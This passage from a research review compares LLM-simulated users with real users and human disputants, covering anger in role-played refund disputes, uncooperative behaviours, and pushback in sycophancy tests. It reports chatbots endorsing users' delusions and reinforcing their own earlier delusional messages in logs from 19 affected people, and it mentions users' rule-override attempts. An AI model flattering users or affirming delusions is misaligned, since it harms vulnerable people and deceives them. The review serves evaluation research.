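*Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. Emotional intensity did not differ significantly, so people may bring similar frustration to both but express it less politely to a chatbot. The study looked at the stage where customers explain what they need, so it can't show what happens once a conversation goes wrong.

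Zeng and colleagues found that in conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share of messages flagged for insults, threats or similar hostility rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Attempts to override the chatbot's rules were most common in the first message, so they seem to be mostly planned, while insults build up as people get frustrated. The automatic detector raised many false alarms, particularly for swearing, so the true levels are lower and the size of the rise is uncertain. After correcting for errors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of their messages, including pressure for sexual content and attempts to override its rules.

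In a conflict spiral between two people, each side answers the other's hostility, but a chatbot usually stays polite, so the user may be the only one getting angrier. The chatbot's politeness doesn't necessarily calm the user down. Users were hostile after 3.16% of the chatbot's apologies, compared with 1.66% of its other answers. Much of this difference came from users who were already hostile, and the study can't show that apologies provoke anyone. Still, a simulated user based on human arguments might calm down whenever the chatbot apologises, which would make the chatbot look better at handling anger than it is.

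The direction of a result can depend on which outcome is measured. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 students. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, whereas frustration, rewritten prompts and requests for clarification predicted that students would stop using it. An apology can therefore be associated with both more hostility in the next message and more use the following week.

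Most dissatisfied users may not become hostile. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The user gave no visible sign of a problem in 79% of the conversations with a failure, and in 50% of those with more than one user turn. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly without explanation. Some of these users may have been satisfied or busy, since a record can't show why someone left. But a study that counts only insults and complaints will miss many of the conversations that go wrong.

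Conversations between people and chatbots are therefore the better baseline for testing chatbots, although the public collections are old and chatbots have since improved. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests, failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. They tested only single answers because they could not assume that simulated user replies would be valid.

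Harassment rates also depend on who the users are. Zeng and colleagues found that the rate of harassment in users' first messages, sent before the model had said anything, ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% depending on the model. In messages sent after an answer, the rate ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%. Much of the difference between models therefore came from the people each one attracted, so visitors who came to compare chatbots in 2023 are a poor baseline for a test about suicidal teenagers.

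An evaluator also shouldn't estimate how often people get frustrated from conversations chosen because they contain frustration. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses 107 ChatGPT conversations in which 17.8% of user messages follow an answer the user disliked. The original researchers collected conversations with disliked answers, so that percentage is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The data are more useful for the second part of the test, because the users themselves said which answers they disliked.

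### Group chats and voice

Turn-taking and equality become useful again when participants can choose when to speak. In a group chat, one person can send four messages in a row while another says nothing, and a chatbot may have to decide whether to answer at all. If three friends send four messages each and the chatbot answers every one, it sends 12 of the 24 messages, and the Gini coefficient for the four participants is 0.25. If it answers only three times, the coefficient is 0.05. Here the score reflects the chatbot's choice of whether to answer, and simulated friends would need to take part as unevenly as real ones for the test to be realistic. Arguments between people are a sensible baseline for how those friends treat each other.

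In voice conversations, people also pause, interrupt and say "mhm" while the other person is talking. In *NaturalTurn*, Cooney and Reece (2024) show that the results of an analysis depend heavily on what counts as a turn. They divided 1,656 recorded conversations between pairs of strangers into turns in two ways. The simpler method started a new turn whenever the other person said a word, so an "mhm" in the middle of a story split the story into two turns. Their own method joined a speaker's words into one turn across pauses of up to 1.5 seconds and set aside anything the listener said entirely within that turn.

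The average turn lasted 2.9 seconds with the first method and 12.6 seconds with the second. Longer turns were weakly correlated with greater enjoyment with the second method (0.14), but not with the simpler first method (0.002). As with the 50-word pieces on Reddit, whether turn-taking appears to matter can depend on how researchers divide a conversation.

A simulated user that only exchanges finished messages can't interrupt or fall silent, so it can't test how a voice assistant handles either. A model that chooses when to speak may speak much more often than a person would. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares how often people and simulated users talk to an assistant during tasks such as cooking in a virtual world. Their remarks were similar in length, at 5.87 words for people and 7.38 for simulated users. But people spoke 0.39 times per 100 ticks of the world's clock, while simulated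 users spoke 16.10 times, or about 41 times as often. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers measure time, but simulated users spoke much more often by both of their methods.

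## Disputes between language models compared with disputes between people

Language models vary in how they escalate when they answer each other turn by turn. In a simulated quarrel between a buyer and a seller, four models all expressed more anger than people in the same quarrel. In friendly group chats and work meetings, models usually disagree less than people and cause less trouble. Most of these conversations came from models that had to respond to each new message, unlike the scripted GPT-4 dialogues.

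### The dispute over a basketball jersey

The closest comparison uses human disputes from an online experiment with 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025, *KODIS*). Participants role-played a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller believes the listing never named a player and that all sales were final. Each also learns that the other has posted a damaging review. They can argue about the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise.

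The nephew and the shop were fictional, but participants could earn real money. They received $3.50, plus a bonus of up to $3 depending on how far they achieved the goals they had set beforehand. If they reached no agreement, the bonus was $0.70. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), which analyses the same collection, describes the instructions as designed to provoke a dispute, and they often did. In one conversation, the buyer accuses the seller of fraud and ends with "Go screw yourself", and the seller calls the buyer a liar and a thief. Hale and colleagues' first analysis supported the idea that expressing anger leads to a conflict spiral.

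*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* compares 248 of these human disputes with 250 simulated by each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each simulation, one copy of the model played the buyer and another the seller. They exchanged messages until one accepted an offer or walked away.

The researchers gave each copy a personality by listing 15 adjectives, three for each of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). "Very" marked a strong trait and "a bit" a weak one. They chose the traits so that the simulated disputants had about the same mix of personalities as the human ones. No model played a particular participant, so the researchers compared groups of disputes rather than individual people with simulated versions of themselves.

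### How the study measured anger

A program scored the anger in each message, and the sequence of scores formed the dispute's anger trajectory. The researchers compared these trajectories in two ways.

They compared the shapes with dynamic time warping, which allows one dispute to move faster than the other. Suppose anger goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 in one dispute and 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 in another. Compared message by message, the two disputes differ from the second message on. Dynamic time warping matches both 0.1 messages in the first dispute to the single 0.1 message in the second, so the distance between the disputes is 0.

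Human disputes also differ from each other, by an average distance of 0.86. The average distance between a GPT-4.1 dispute and a human one was 1.05, about 0.2 more. This extra distance is the trajectory gap. A smaller gap means that anger in a model's disputes rises and falls more like anger in human disputes.

To compare the amount of anger, the researchers measured the area under each trajectory. They scaled all disputes to the same length, so the area is roughly the average level of anger and doesn't show whether anger grew. A dispute with anger levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has the same area, 0.5, as one with levels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, although the first escalates and the second calms down.

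### Angrier than people, but not always more likely to walk away

The table shows the main results. Each model's anger figure is the human average of 0.286 plus the difference from that average that the study reports. The strategy gap, explained below, measures how much a model's mix of negotiating strategies differed from people's.

| | Trajectory gap | Average anger | Walked away | Average rounds | Strategy gap |
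|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.286 | 13% | 5.48 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.195 | 0.469 | 22% | 6.56 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.465 | 0.472 | 18% | 8.26 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.345 | 0.498 | 53% | 11.63 | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.363 | 0.653 | 0% | 7.34 | 0.018 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people on both measures of anger. Claude expressed more than twice as much anger as people but almost never walked away. Gemini expressed less anger than Claude but walked away from more than half of its disputes. How angry a model sounds is therefore a poor predictor of whether its disputes will end with someone walking away.

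Anger also varied less across the models' disputes than across people's. Some human pairs stayed calm and others were furious, whereas a given model's disputes tended to resemble each other. GPT-4.1's disputes varied more than those of most other models, but less than people's.

The anger scores may be too high for some of the models' messages. In a sample dispute between two copies of Claude, the buyer writes "I appreciate you offering to remove your review" and explains why an apology still matters. The program gave this message 0.87 for anger, almost as much as the buyer's opening complaint. The score may reflect the subject, a hurtful review, more than the tone. The researchers had people check the labels for negotiating strategy but describe no such check for anger.

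The study also measured how much the two sides adapted their wording to each other. Each message's score was its similarity to the closest match among the other side's next three messages, adjusted for how similar the messages in that conversation were in general. People's average score was 0.311, and every model's average was within 0.014 of that. The models adapted their wording about as much as people did, even though their anger was quite different.

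The researchers compared strategies using a theory that divides negotiating moves into appeals to interests, rights and power. "I understand you want this refund because of your nephew" appeals to interests. Citing a no-refunds policy appeals to rights, and threatening to post more bad reviews appeals to power. GPT-4.1 labelled the messages, with 81% accuracy on a sample that people had checked. Claude's mix of strategies was by far the closest to people's, but its average level of anger was the furthest from theirs. GPT-4.1 was the closest on anger, so the choice of simulator depends on which measure an evaluator uses.

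The walk-away rates are also hard to compare, because people could not make a final offer or leave until they had exchanged eight messages, and they had a reason to stay. A deal could be worth more than the $0.70 they received without one.

### Personality and escalation

Many developers give simulated users personalities, assuming that an agreeable model will behave like an agreeable person. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* with the same 248 human disputes. They simulated 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then estimated how each side's traits affected its behaviour and results.

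In all three models, more agreeable negotiators got worse deals, whereas no trait significantly predicted how good a deal people got. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, and their partners were more likely to accept one, but none of the models reproduced this pattern. Extraverted people made more competitive moves (appeals to rights or power), as did extraverted copies of GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

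Some of the contrasts between people and models are weaker than they look. Extraversion had a significant effect on GPT-4o mini's deals, with an estimate of 1.67 points, but not on people's. The human estimate, −2.18, was larger in magnitude but much more uncertain, so extraversion may also affect people's deals, but 248 disputes were too few to confirm it. The contrast for agreeableness is clearer, at −4.38 for GPT-4o mini and 0.69 for people. However, the researchers had set agreeable models to give apologies a higher priority, following a pattern in the human data, so the trait changed the models' priorities as well as their behavior.

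Kwon and colleagues also measured escalation directly. Their escalation rate is the share of the other side's non-competitive messages that a speaker answers competitively. If the seller sends ten calm messages and the buyer answers two of them with threats, the buyer's escalation rate is 20%. The de-escalation rate is the share of the other side's competitive messages that a speaker answers without competing.

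GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude hardly escalated and usually answered competitive messages calmly. People sometimes escalated and sometimes replied calmly. Claude's low escalation rate complicates the finding that it was the angriest model, because its messages could score highly for anger without containing threats or demands. The escalation rate also counts a polite statement that the shop doesn't give refunds as an appeal to rights, so a seller who calmly repeats the policy could appear to be escalating.

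The models' instructions may explain some of their behavior. People usually argued about the facts first and turned to proposals and concessions later, while most of the models began with proposals and made concessions earlier. Kwon and colleagues had told the models to offer at least one compromise or concession whenever they rejected an offer, and to negotiate over at least three issues. People given the same instructions might also have spent less time arguing about what the listing said.

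### Missing misunderstandings and unanswered questions

People can make a conversation difficult without getting angry, by misunderstanding each other, dodging questions, interrupting or wandering off the subject. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) counts ten kinds of such behaviour in a test called CoCoEval. The test uses 300 conversations from business, academic and government meetings and from debates. A model receives 30 turns and a summary of what came before, then writes the next 30 turns for everyone involved. A judge model counts the behaviours in those turns and in what the people actually said next.

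The table shows the averages for GPT-4.1 when it wrote one turn at a time. The last column is for a version that the researchers trained further on human conversations.

| Behaviour, per 30 turns | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Not answering a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
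| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Logical contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

GPT-4.1 repeated itself and gave redundant information more often than people did, but six of the other eight behaviours were almost absent. Further training brought most of them closer to human levels but made the repetition far worse. In one example, the trained model had members of a design team do little but agree with each other, saying things like "Exactly" and "That's right."

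Persistent disagreement, which means continuing to reject a position despite consensus or good evidence, was instead more common in GPT-4.1 than in people. All of the model's cases came from one collection of formal debates, where it averaged 1.40 per 30 turns, compared with 0.34 for people. The model could be stubborn when the setting called for two opposing sides, but it never interrupted anyone, while the human debaters averaged 1.80 interruptions.

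The figures for unclear intent and unanswered questions in human disputes are probably too high. In a sample of 1,080 turns, the judge model found 42 turns with unclear intent and 38 unanswered questions, while human annotators found averages of 9.8 and 16.8. Even so, GPT-4.1's score of zero for both suggests that its speakers were unusually clear and helpful.

Kamoi and colleagues then tried a prompt that listed the ten behaviours and told the model to include them as often as they had occurred in the conversation so far. They scored each conversation for collaborativeness from 1 to 10, and the human conversations averaged 5.7.

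| Model and method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt listing the behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one turn at a time | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1, all 30 turns at once | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.1, one turn at a time | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.1, all 30 turns at once | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, one turn at a time | 9.9 | 1.4 |

When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, one change to the prompt turned its speakers from much more cooperative than people to much less cooperative. The same change had almost no effect when the model wrote all 30 turns in a single output. This is good evidence that generating a whole dialogue at once can make models look more agreeable than they are when they write turn by turn. However, the experiment did not test separate models with private aims, because one model wrote for every speaker.

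GPT-5.1 came fairly close to the human average with the second prompt, but partly because its simulated people misunderstood each other unnaturally often. In one simulated meeting, a PhD student misunderstands a professor's proposal, the professor corrects the mistake, and another student then repeats it. This problem would not show up in a single cooperation score, because too much of one behaviour can offset too little of another.

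### Friendly chats and changes of opinion

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, put eight models into simulated chatrooms with assigned topics and roles such as teacher or engineer. The models used fewer words expressing disagreement or negation than people did, and their tone was more positive. They also kept returning to whatever came up first. If someone mentioned a park, the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there.

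In the human conversations, pairs of paid strangers chatted about general-interest topics or played invented characters. The simulated chats had no conflict to resolve either, as Bian and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that models are even more agreeable than people in pleasant conversations, but don't show whether models would stay agreeable in a quarrel. The tone also varied by model. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was no more positive than people in one of the two human collections.

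Models may also give up their opinions too easily. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 697 groups of four people discuss controversial statements, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 6 before and after each discussion. They then gave models the participants' backgrounds and opening opinions and had the models hold the same discussions.

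People's private opinions moved only slightly closer together. The standard deviation of ratings within a group, which measures how far apart they are, fell by 0.10. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, played the participants, it fell by 0.34. Training the model on human discussions reduced the fall to 0.06. One participant distrusted the mainstream news from beginning to end, but the model without this training, playing that person, announced "a change of heart" and moved from one end of the scale to the other.

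Chuang and colleagues found that people tended to move towards the opinion of their first discussion partner, and that the untrained model did so more strongly than people did. In a dispute, this could make models reconcile when people would continue to disagree.

In one simulated forum, discussions started out more hostile than real ones but did not escalate. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares simulated discussions about technology with real ones from Voat, a site similar to Reddit, using a score for toxic language. Opening posts averaged 0.116 in the simulation and 0.031 on Voat. Simulated comments averaged 0.161, which was lower than on Voat. Comments deep in a simulated thread were no more toxic than earlier ones, once the researchers allowed for the difference between posts and comments.

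### Polite discussions with aggressive decisions

In an early comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played it separately, with one model writing the whole team's discussion. The same version of GPT-4 wrote D'Costa and colleagues' dialogues.

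The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". But longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions, and GPT-4o's decisions became more aggressive than the experts'. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. These models are old, but the experiment shows why a conversation's tone is a poor guide to what participants will do.

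### Why the results point in different directions

The studies gave models very different reasons to argue. In the jersey dispute, the instructions told each side that the other had cheated or insulted them, while in the chatrooms models had a topic and others to discuss it with. Models that express more anger than people in the first situation and less disagreement in the second may be exaggerating the mood of the scenario they are given. No study has tested this by giving the same models, and people, both a friendly and a hostile version of one conversation.

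Changing the prompt or the model can also reverse a result. GPT-4.1's speakers were too cooperative with one prompt and too difficult with another. In the same dispute, Gemini walked away about four times as often as people, and Claude almost never did. It is therefore wrong to say in general that models are too polite to simulate conflict or that they escalate too much.

Low variety is a more consistent problem. Models varied less than people in how their anger developed, their chatroom messages were more alike, and their opinions converged more. In the wargame, even extreme personalities changed nothing. But the number of rounds in the jersey dispute varied more for three of the four models than for people, perhaps partly because people had to exchange at least eight messages.

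Too little variety among simulated users can matter in a safety evaluation even if their average anger is right. Suppose half of real users are calm, with an anger score of 0.1, and half are furious, with a score of 0.9. Simulated users who all score 0.5 have the same average, but a chatbot tested on them is never tested on a furious user.

Newer models may behave differently. Apart from some small models, the three commercial models in CoCoEval were the most recent ones used to simulate people in these comparisons. The newest of the three, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025.

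### Turn-taking and equality are still untested

None of these studies tested whether turn-taking or equality of participation predicts how a conversation ends. Most could not have tested this for turn-taking, because they controlled who could speak next. In KODIS, participants had to wait for a reply before sending another message, so the turn-taking index is always 1 and the message counts are almost equal. Chuang and colleagues also made speakers alternate, and Bian and colleagues had them speak in a fixed order.

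Researchers could still use the jersey disputes to study equality of words. They could calculate each side's share of the words, test whether an uneven split predicts that someone will walk away, and check whether the same is true of the models. The 248 human disputes contain only about 32 walk-aways, so researchers would need more disputes from the KODIS collection. They couldn't run this test on Claude, because it never walks away.

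CoCoEval is more promising for studying turn-taking because its human meetings have uneven participation and the models choose who speaks next. Researchers could compare how evenly real and simulated speakers take part. But they would first need to define what counts as a good or bad ending, since 30 turns from the middle of a meeting often have neither.

Even a clear result from KODIS would describe people acting out a dispute over a jersey, and a model that matched the data perfectly would have learned to imitate that role-play. The creators of the simulations acknowledge that role-play may not reflect how people behave in real disputes. Someone who has really lost $75 and been publicly insulted might get angrier than a paid participant, or might close the chat after one message.

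## How simulated and real users react to a chatbot

A multi-turn sycophancy test needs a simulated user that reacts to corrections and flattery roughly as people do. Several studies have compared simulated and real reactions directly and found that some simulators argue at different points in a conversation than people do, flatter the chatbot more, and rarely lose interest.

### Escalation as feedback

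In a conflict spiral between people, each person's message pushes the other's next message further in the same direction. The same feedback can occur between a user and a sycophantic chatbot, who stay friendly while their shared belief becomes more extreme.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. These are largely the same logs as in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades over time.

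| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and average effects are in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A user's delusional message has a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halves in less than one turn. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages lasts longer, so it builds up. On average, it multiplied the odds of another delusional message from the chatbot by about three.

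When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the data significantly worse. This supports the two-way loop that *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* described in theory. It doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the users' beliefs, because something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could have affected the users' messages and, through them, the chatbots' replies. The sample also consists of severe cases.

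If the loop works this way, a test has to reproduce both sides of it. The simulated user must respond to the chatbot as a person would, and the chatbot's earlier mistakes must stay in the conversation so that it can repeat them or recover. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing recovery separately, since most evaluations check only whether a chatbot avoids sending a harmful message.

### When people push back

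Huang tested one part of the loop, how users react when a chatbot disagrees with them. Huang took WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 and cut each one after a reply in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own. A simulator received the conversation up to that point and either wrote the user's next message or declined to reply. A judge model then labelled the real and simulated messages one at a time, without being told which were real.

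The main comparison covers 855 challenges, where the assistant disagreed with the user, and 922 endorsements, where it agreed. Both the real user and the simulator replied to each one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model called Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

Huang expresses the difference as a stance gap, D:

D = (simulated pushback after challenges − simulated pushback after endorsements) − (real pushback after challenges − real pushback after endorsements)

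For Luna, D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points. Huang reports this as −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.08. A negative score means the simulator changes its behaviour less than people do. If a simulator pushed back 10 percentage points more often than people in both situations, D would be 0, so the score measures sensitivity to the assistant's stance, not the overall amount of pushback.

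Luna did react to challenges by writing that the assistant had misread the request, with phrases like "I meant". It did this after 21.2% of challenges and 3.5% of endorsements, while real users did it after 5.7% and 2.8%. The study counts such messages as repair, not pushback, but the two are hard to tell apart. Of 40 repairs that a language model read closely, 19 reinterpreted the request, often by inventing something the user had never mentioned, and 19 repeated it in different words. Counting between 30% and 50% of repairs as pushback gives a D of −0.08 to −0.05. Counting all of them gives +0.03, which is not significantly different from 0.

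The human figure may also be too high for typical challenges, because the study selected unusually clear ones. In a random sample of 50 challenges, people pushed back only 8–10% of the time, about as often as they did after endorsements. Fifty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but people may hardly react to mild disagreement.

### A simulated user who knows the right answer

Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right. A judge model assessed the assistant's position in each conversation. When the assistant had endorsed the user's claim, the judge assessed that claim.

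| Pushback | Judge considered the assistant right | Judge considered the assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Luna, after a challenge | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Luna, after an endorsement | 16.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever and the black hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, objected that it fails because the infinite time comes from the choice of coordinates. In 20 conversations where the assistant had endorsed a user's mistaken claim, Luna corrected the claim in 10, and the real users corrected it in none.

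The table also shows why Luna's two overall rates are equal. Luna pushed back slightly more after challenges than after endorsements when the assistant was right, and more after endorsements when the assistant was wrong. The two differences roughly cancelled out.

The top left and bottom right of the table matter most for a sycophancy test. When the assistant correctly challenges the user, Luna pushes back about as often as people do, so the first round of pressure may be realistic. But when the assistant has just endorsed a false belief, about 12 in 100 real users would object, compared with 58 in 100 simulated ones. Luna would therefore give the assistant nearly five times as many chances to reconsider. That could stop a delusional spiral that would continue with a real user, making the assistant look better at recovering than it is.

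Huang did not plan the analysis of correctness in advance, so its results are less secure than the main comparison. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Luna, so the two may make the same errors about what is right. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a subset of 144 challenges instead, Luna's pushback still rose from 25.4% when the assistant was right to 49.5% when it was wrong, but people's pushback also rose, from 13.8% to 26.6%. For challenges, "wrong" could also mean that the assistant had refused or objected without good reason, which a user can notice without being an expert.

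### Other simulators and two attempted fixes

Other models behaved differently when given much the same instructions. The figures for real users vary slightly because the Claude models ran on only 200 conversations and each row includes only conversations with a reply.

| Simulator | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference | Real users' difference | D in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
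| Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 | 12.3 | −12 |
| Sol 6.1 | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 | 11.8 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 | 11.8 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 | 12.0 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 | 11.8 | +8 |

Sonnet and Opus reacted to the assistant's stance about as much as people did but pushed back more than twice as often. Haiku came closest to the human amount of pushback, though the sample was too small to tell whether its sensitivity to stance differed from Luna's or real users'. Sol, another GPT model, was more sensitive to stance than Luna but, like Luna, tended to dispute whatever it considered wrong. An evaluator would choose Haiku based on the overall rate of pushback but might choose Sol based on D.

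Huang tried to fix Luna in two ways. One was showing it the real next messages from three similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. For comparison, Huang also tried three random real messages. Both kinds of example lowered Luna's pushback to about 24%, but it still argued almost equally often after challenges and endorsements. Luna seems to have learned from the examples how people write, but not when they object.

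The other fix was an instruction to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. In 360 conversations, the difference between Luna's pushback after challenges and after endorsements rose to 12 points, close to the 10 points for real users in that sample. But Luna still checked facts. When the assistant wrongly challenged the user, Luna's pushback barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. Most of the improvement came from cases where the assistant endorsed a false claim, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. Luna may simply have followed the instruction about what to react to. It also declined to reply more often, in 13.1% of cases instead of 3.5%.

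The second fix is still useful for sycophancy tests because it reduces the unrealistic self-correction that could interrupt a spiral. Even with this fix, Luna would object to an endorsed mistake 41.3% of the time, far more often than people do.

### How far the result depends on the judge

All these percentages depend on which messages a judge model labels as pushback. The main judge, Sol 6.1, was also one of the simulators. It found only about 45% of the disagreements labelled in a public collection of conversations, although most of the messages it flagged were real disagreements. It also missed some short messages in which real users repeated a request that the assistant had challenged. Missing those would make people seem less sensitive to challenges than they are, so the true gap between people and Luna could be larger.

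Two other judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled 100 conversations each. Opus also gave a negative D, but Sonnet, run without extended reasoning, gave +0.02. Sonnet's result is weak evidence against the main result because 100 conversations are too few to distinguish −12 points from 0. The margin of error was about 4.5 points on either side with 1,777 conversations, and would be roughly 19 points with 100.

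The selection of conversations may affect the result as much as the judge does. Huang used different methods to find the challenges and the endorsements, which also differ in date, subject and position in the conversation. In the largest batch selected by a single method, D was −0.08, with an interval from −0.16 to 0. Luna probably reacts too little to the assistant's stance, but the size of the gap is uncertain. No human labelled the messages under the study's own definitions, which would be the obvious next check.

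### The pressure that sycophancy tests apply

Sycophancy tests usually set in advance whether the simulated user pushes back. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), every user message after the first restates the claim the user wants the model to accept, so the user can't react to the model's replies. The SPINE user reacts to each reply but has to object every time. In *FIGS*, the simulated user follows a plan for five messages while adapting to the model's answers. It accepts correction in about a third of the scenarios, pushes back in another third and presses repeatedly in the rest.

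None of these mixtures comes from observed behaviour. Huang found that about one user in five pushes back after a clear challenge, but the study left out conversations where a dispute was already under way, so it can't show how many users would object a second time or a tenth. People who have already objected once are probably more likely than others to object again. A collapse rate from SPINE describes what happens if a user keeps objecting. Converting it into a rate for ordinary conversations would require knowing how many users do.

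The kind of pressure also changes which model looks worst. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026; a different Huang) had 11 models judge 240 moral dilemmas. They then replayed each answer, added one line from a user, and asked again. The control omitted only that line, so the difference between the two versions in how often a model changed its answer measured the line's effect.

Some user lines stated the opposite view, while others questioned the answer without offering an alternative. GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when a fairly confident user stated the opposite view, and 4.7 points more often when the user only voiced mild doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mild doubt had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite view. Across ten models, the correlation between rankings from the two kinds of line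 averaged −0.01. A simulator that mostly questions answers and one that mostly states views could therefore rank models in unrelated ways, even if both push back equally often. The rankings were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no.

Huang's study counts doubts, disputes and insistence together as pushback, so it is unclear which kind real users favour. Emotional pressure raises the same problem. Tang and colleagues found that a target model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of plain objections. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so its timing may explain some of the difference. But if the difference is real, a simulator that rarely appeals to emotion would make models look firmer than one that often does.

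Huang and Zhang also point out that a model that changes its answer may be correcting itself. With a simulator like Luna, which mostly objects when the assistant is wrong, many changes would be improvements. An evaluator who counted every change as sycophancy would penalise a model for accepting a valid objection.

### Flattery in both directions

Users can also encourage sycophancy by being pleasant. *PRISM-X* studied this with 530 people from 52 countries. Each person talked to four versions of a language model, usually for about five turns. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's background, values and stated preferences about AI. The simulated participants talked to the same four versions about the same broad subjects.

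A judge model scored each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which for users meant excessively praising or agreeing with the assistant. The researchers used regressions to estimate how one party's score predicted the other's next score, controlling for the other's previous score. They did the same for relationship-seeking, which means treating the other party as a friend and trying to build a bond. This part of the study used conversations with at least three user turns and the two models the researchers had further trained on people's preferences.

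| Effect of a one-point higher score | With real users | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Model's sycophancy on the user's next message | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's sycophancy on the model's reply | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Model's relationship-seeking on the user's next message | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |
| User's relationship-seeking on the model's reply | +0.139 | −0.084 |

If a user's message scores 3 points higher for sycophancy, the model's reply would score about 0.45 points higher with a real user (3 × 0.151), but about 0.25 points lower with a simulated one. With real users, more sycophancy from the model also went with more from the user.

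The slopes for people and their simulated twins are similar only in the first row, though Huang cites this study as showing that they are similar. GPT-4o reacted to the model's sycophancy about as much as people did, but its messages had the opposite effect on the model from theirs. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the users' messages. GPT-4o flattered the assistant heavily from its second message onwards, while 90% of real users got the lowest possible score for flattery. A model may react differently to extra praise from a previously reserved user than to extra praise in a conversation already full of it.

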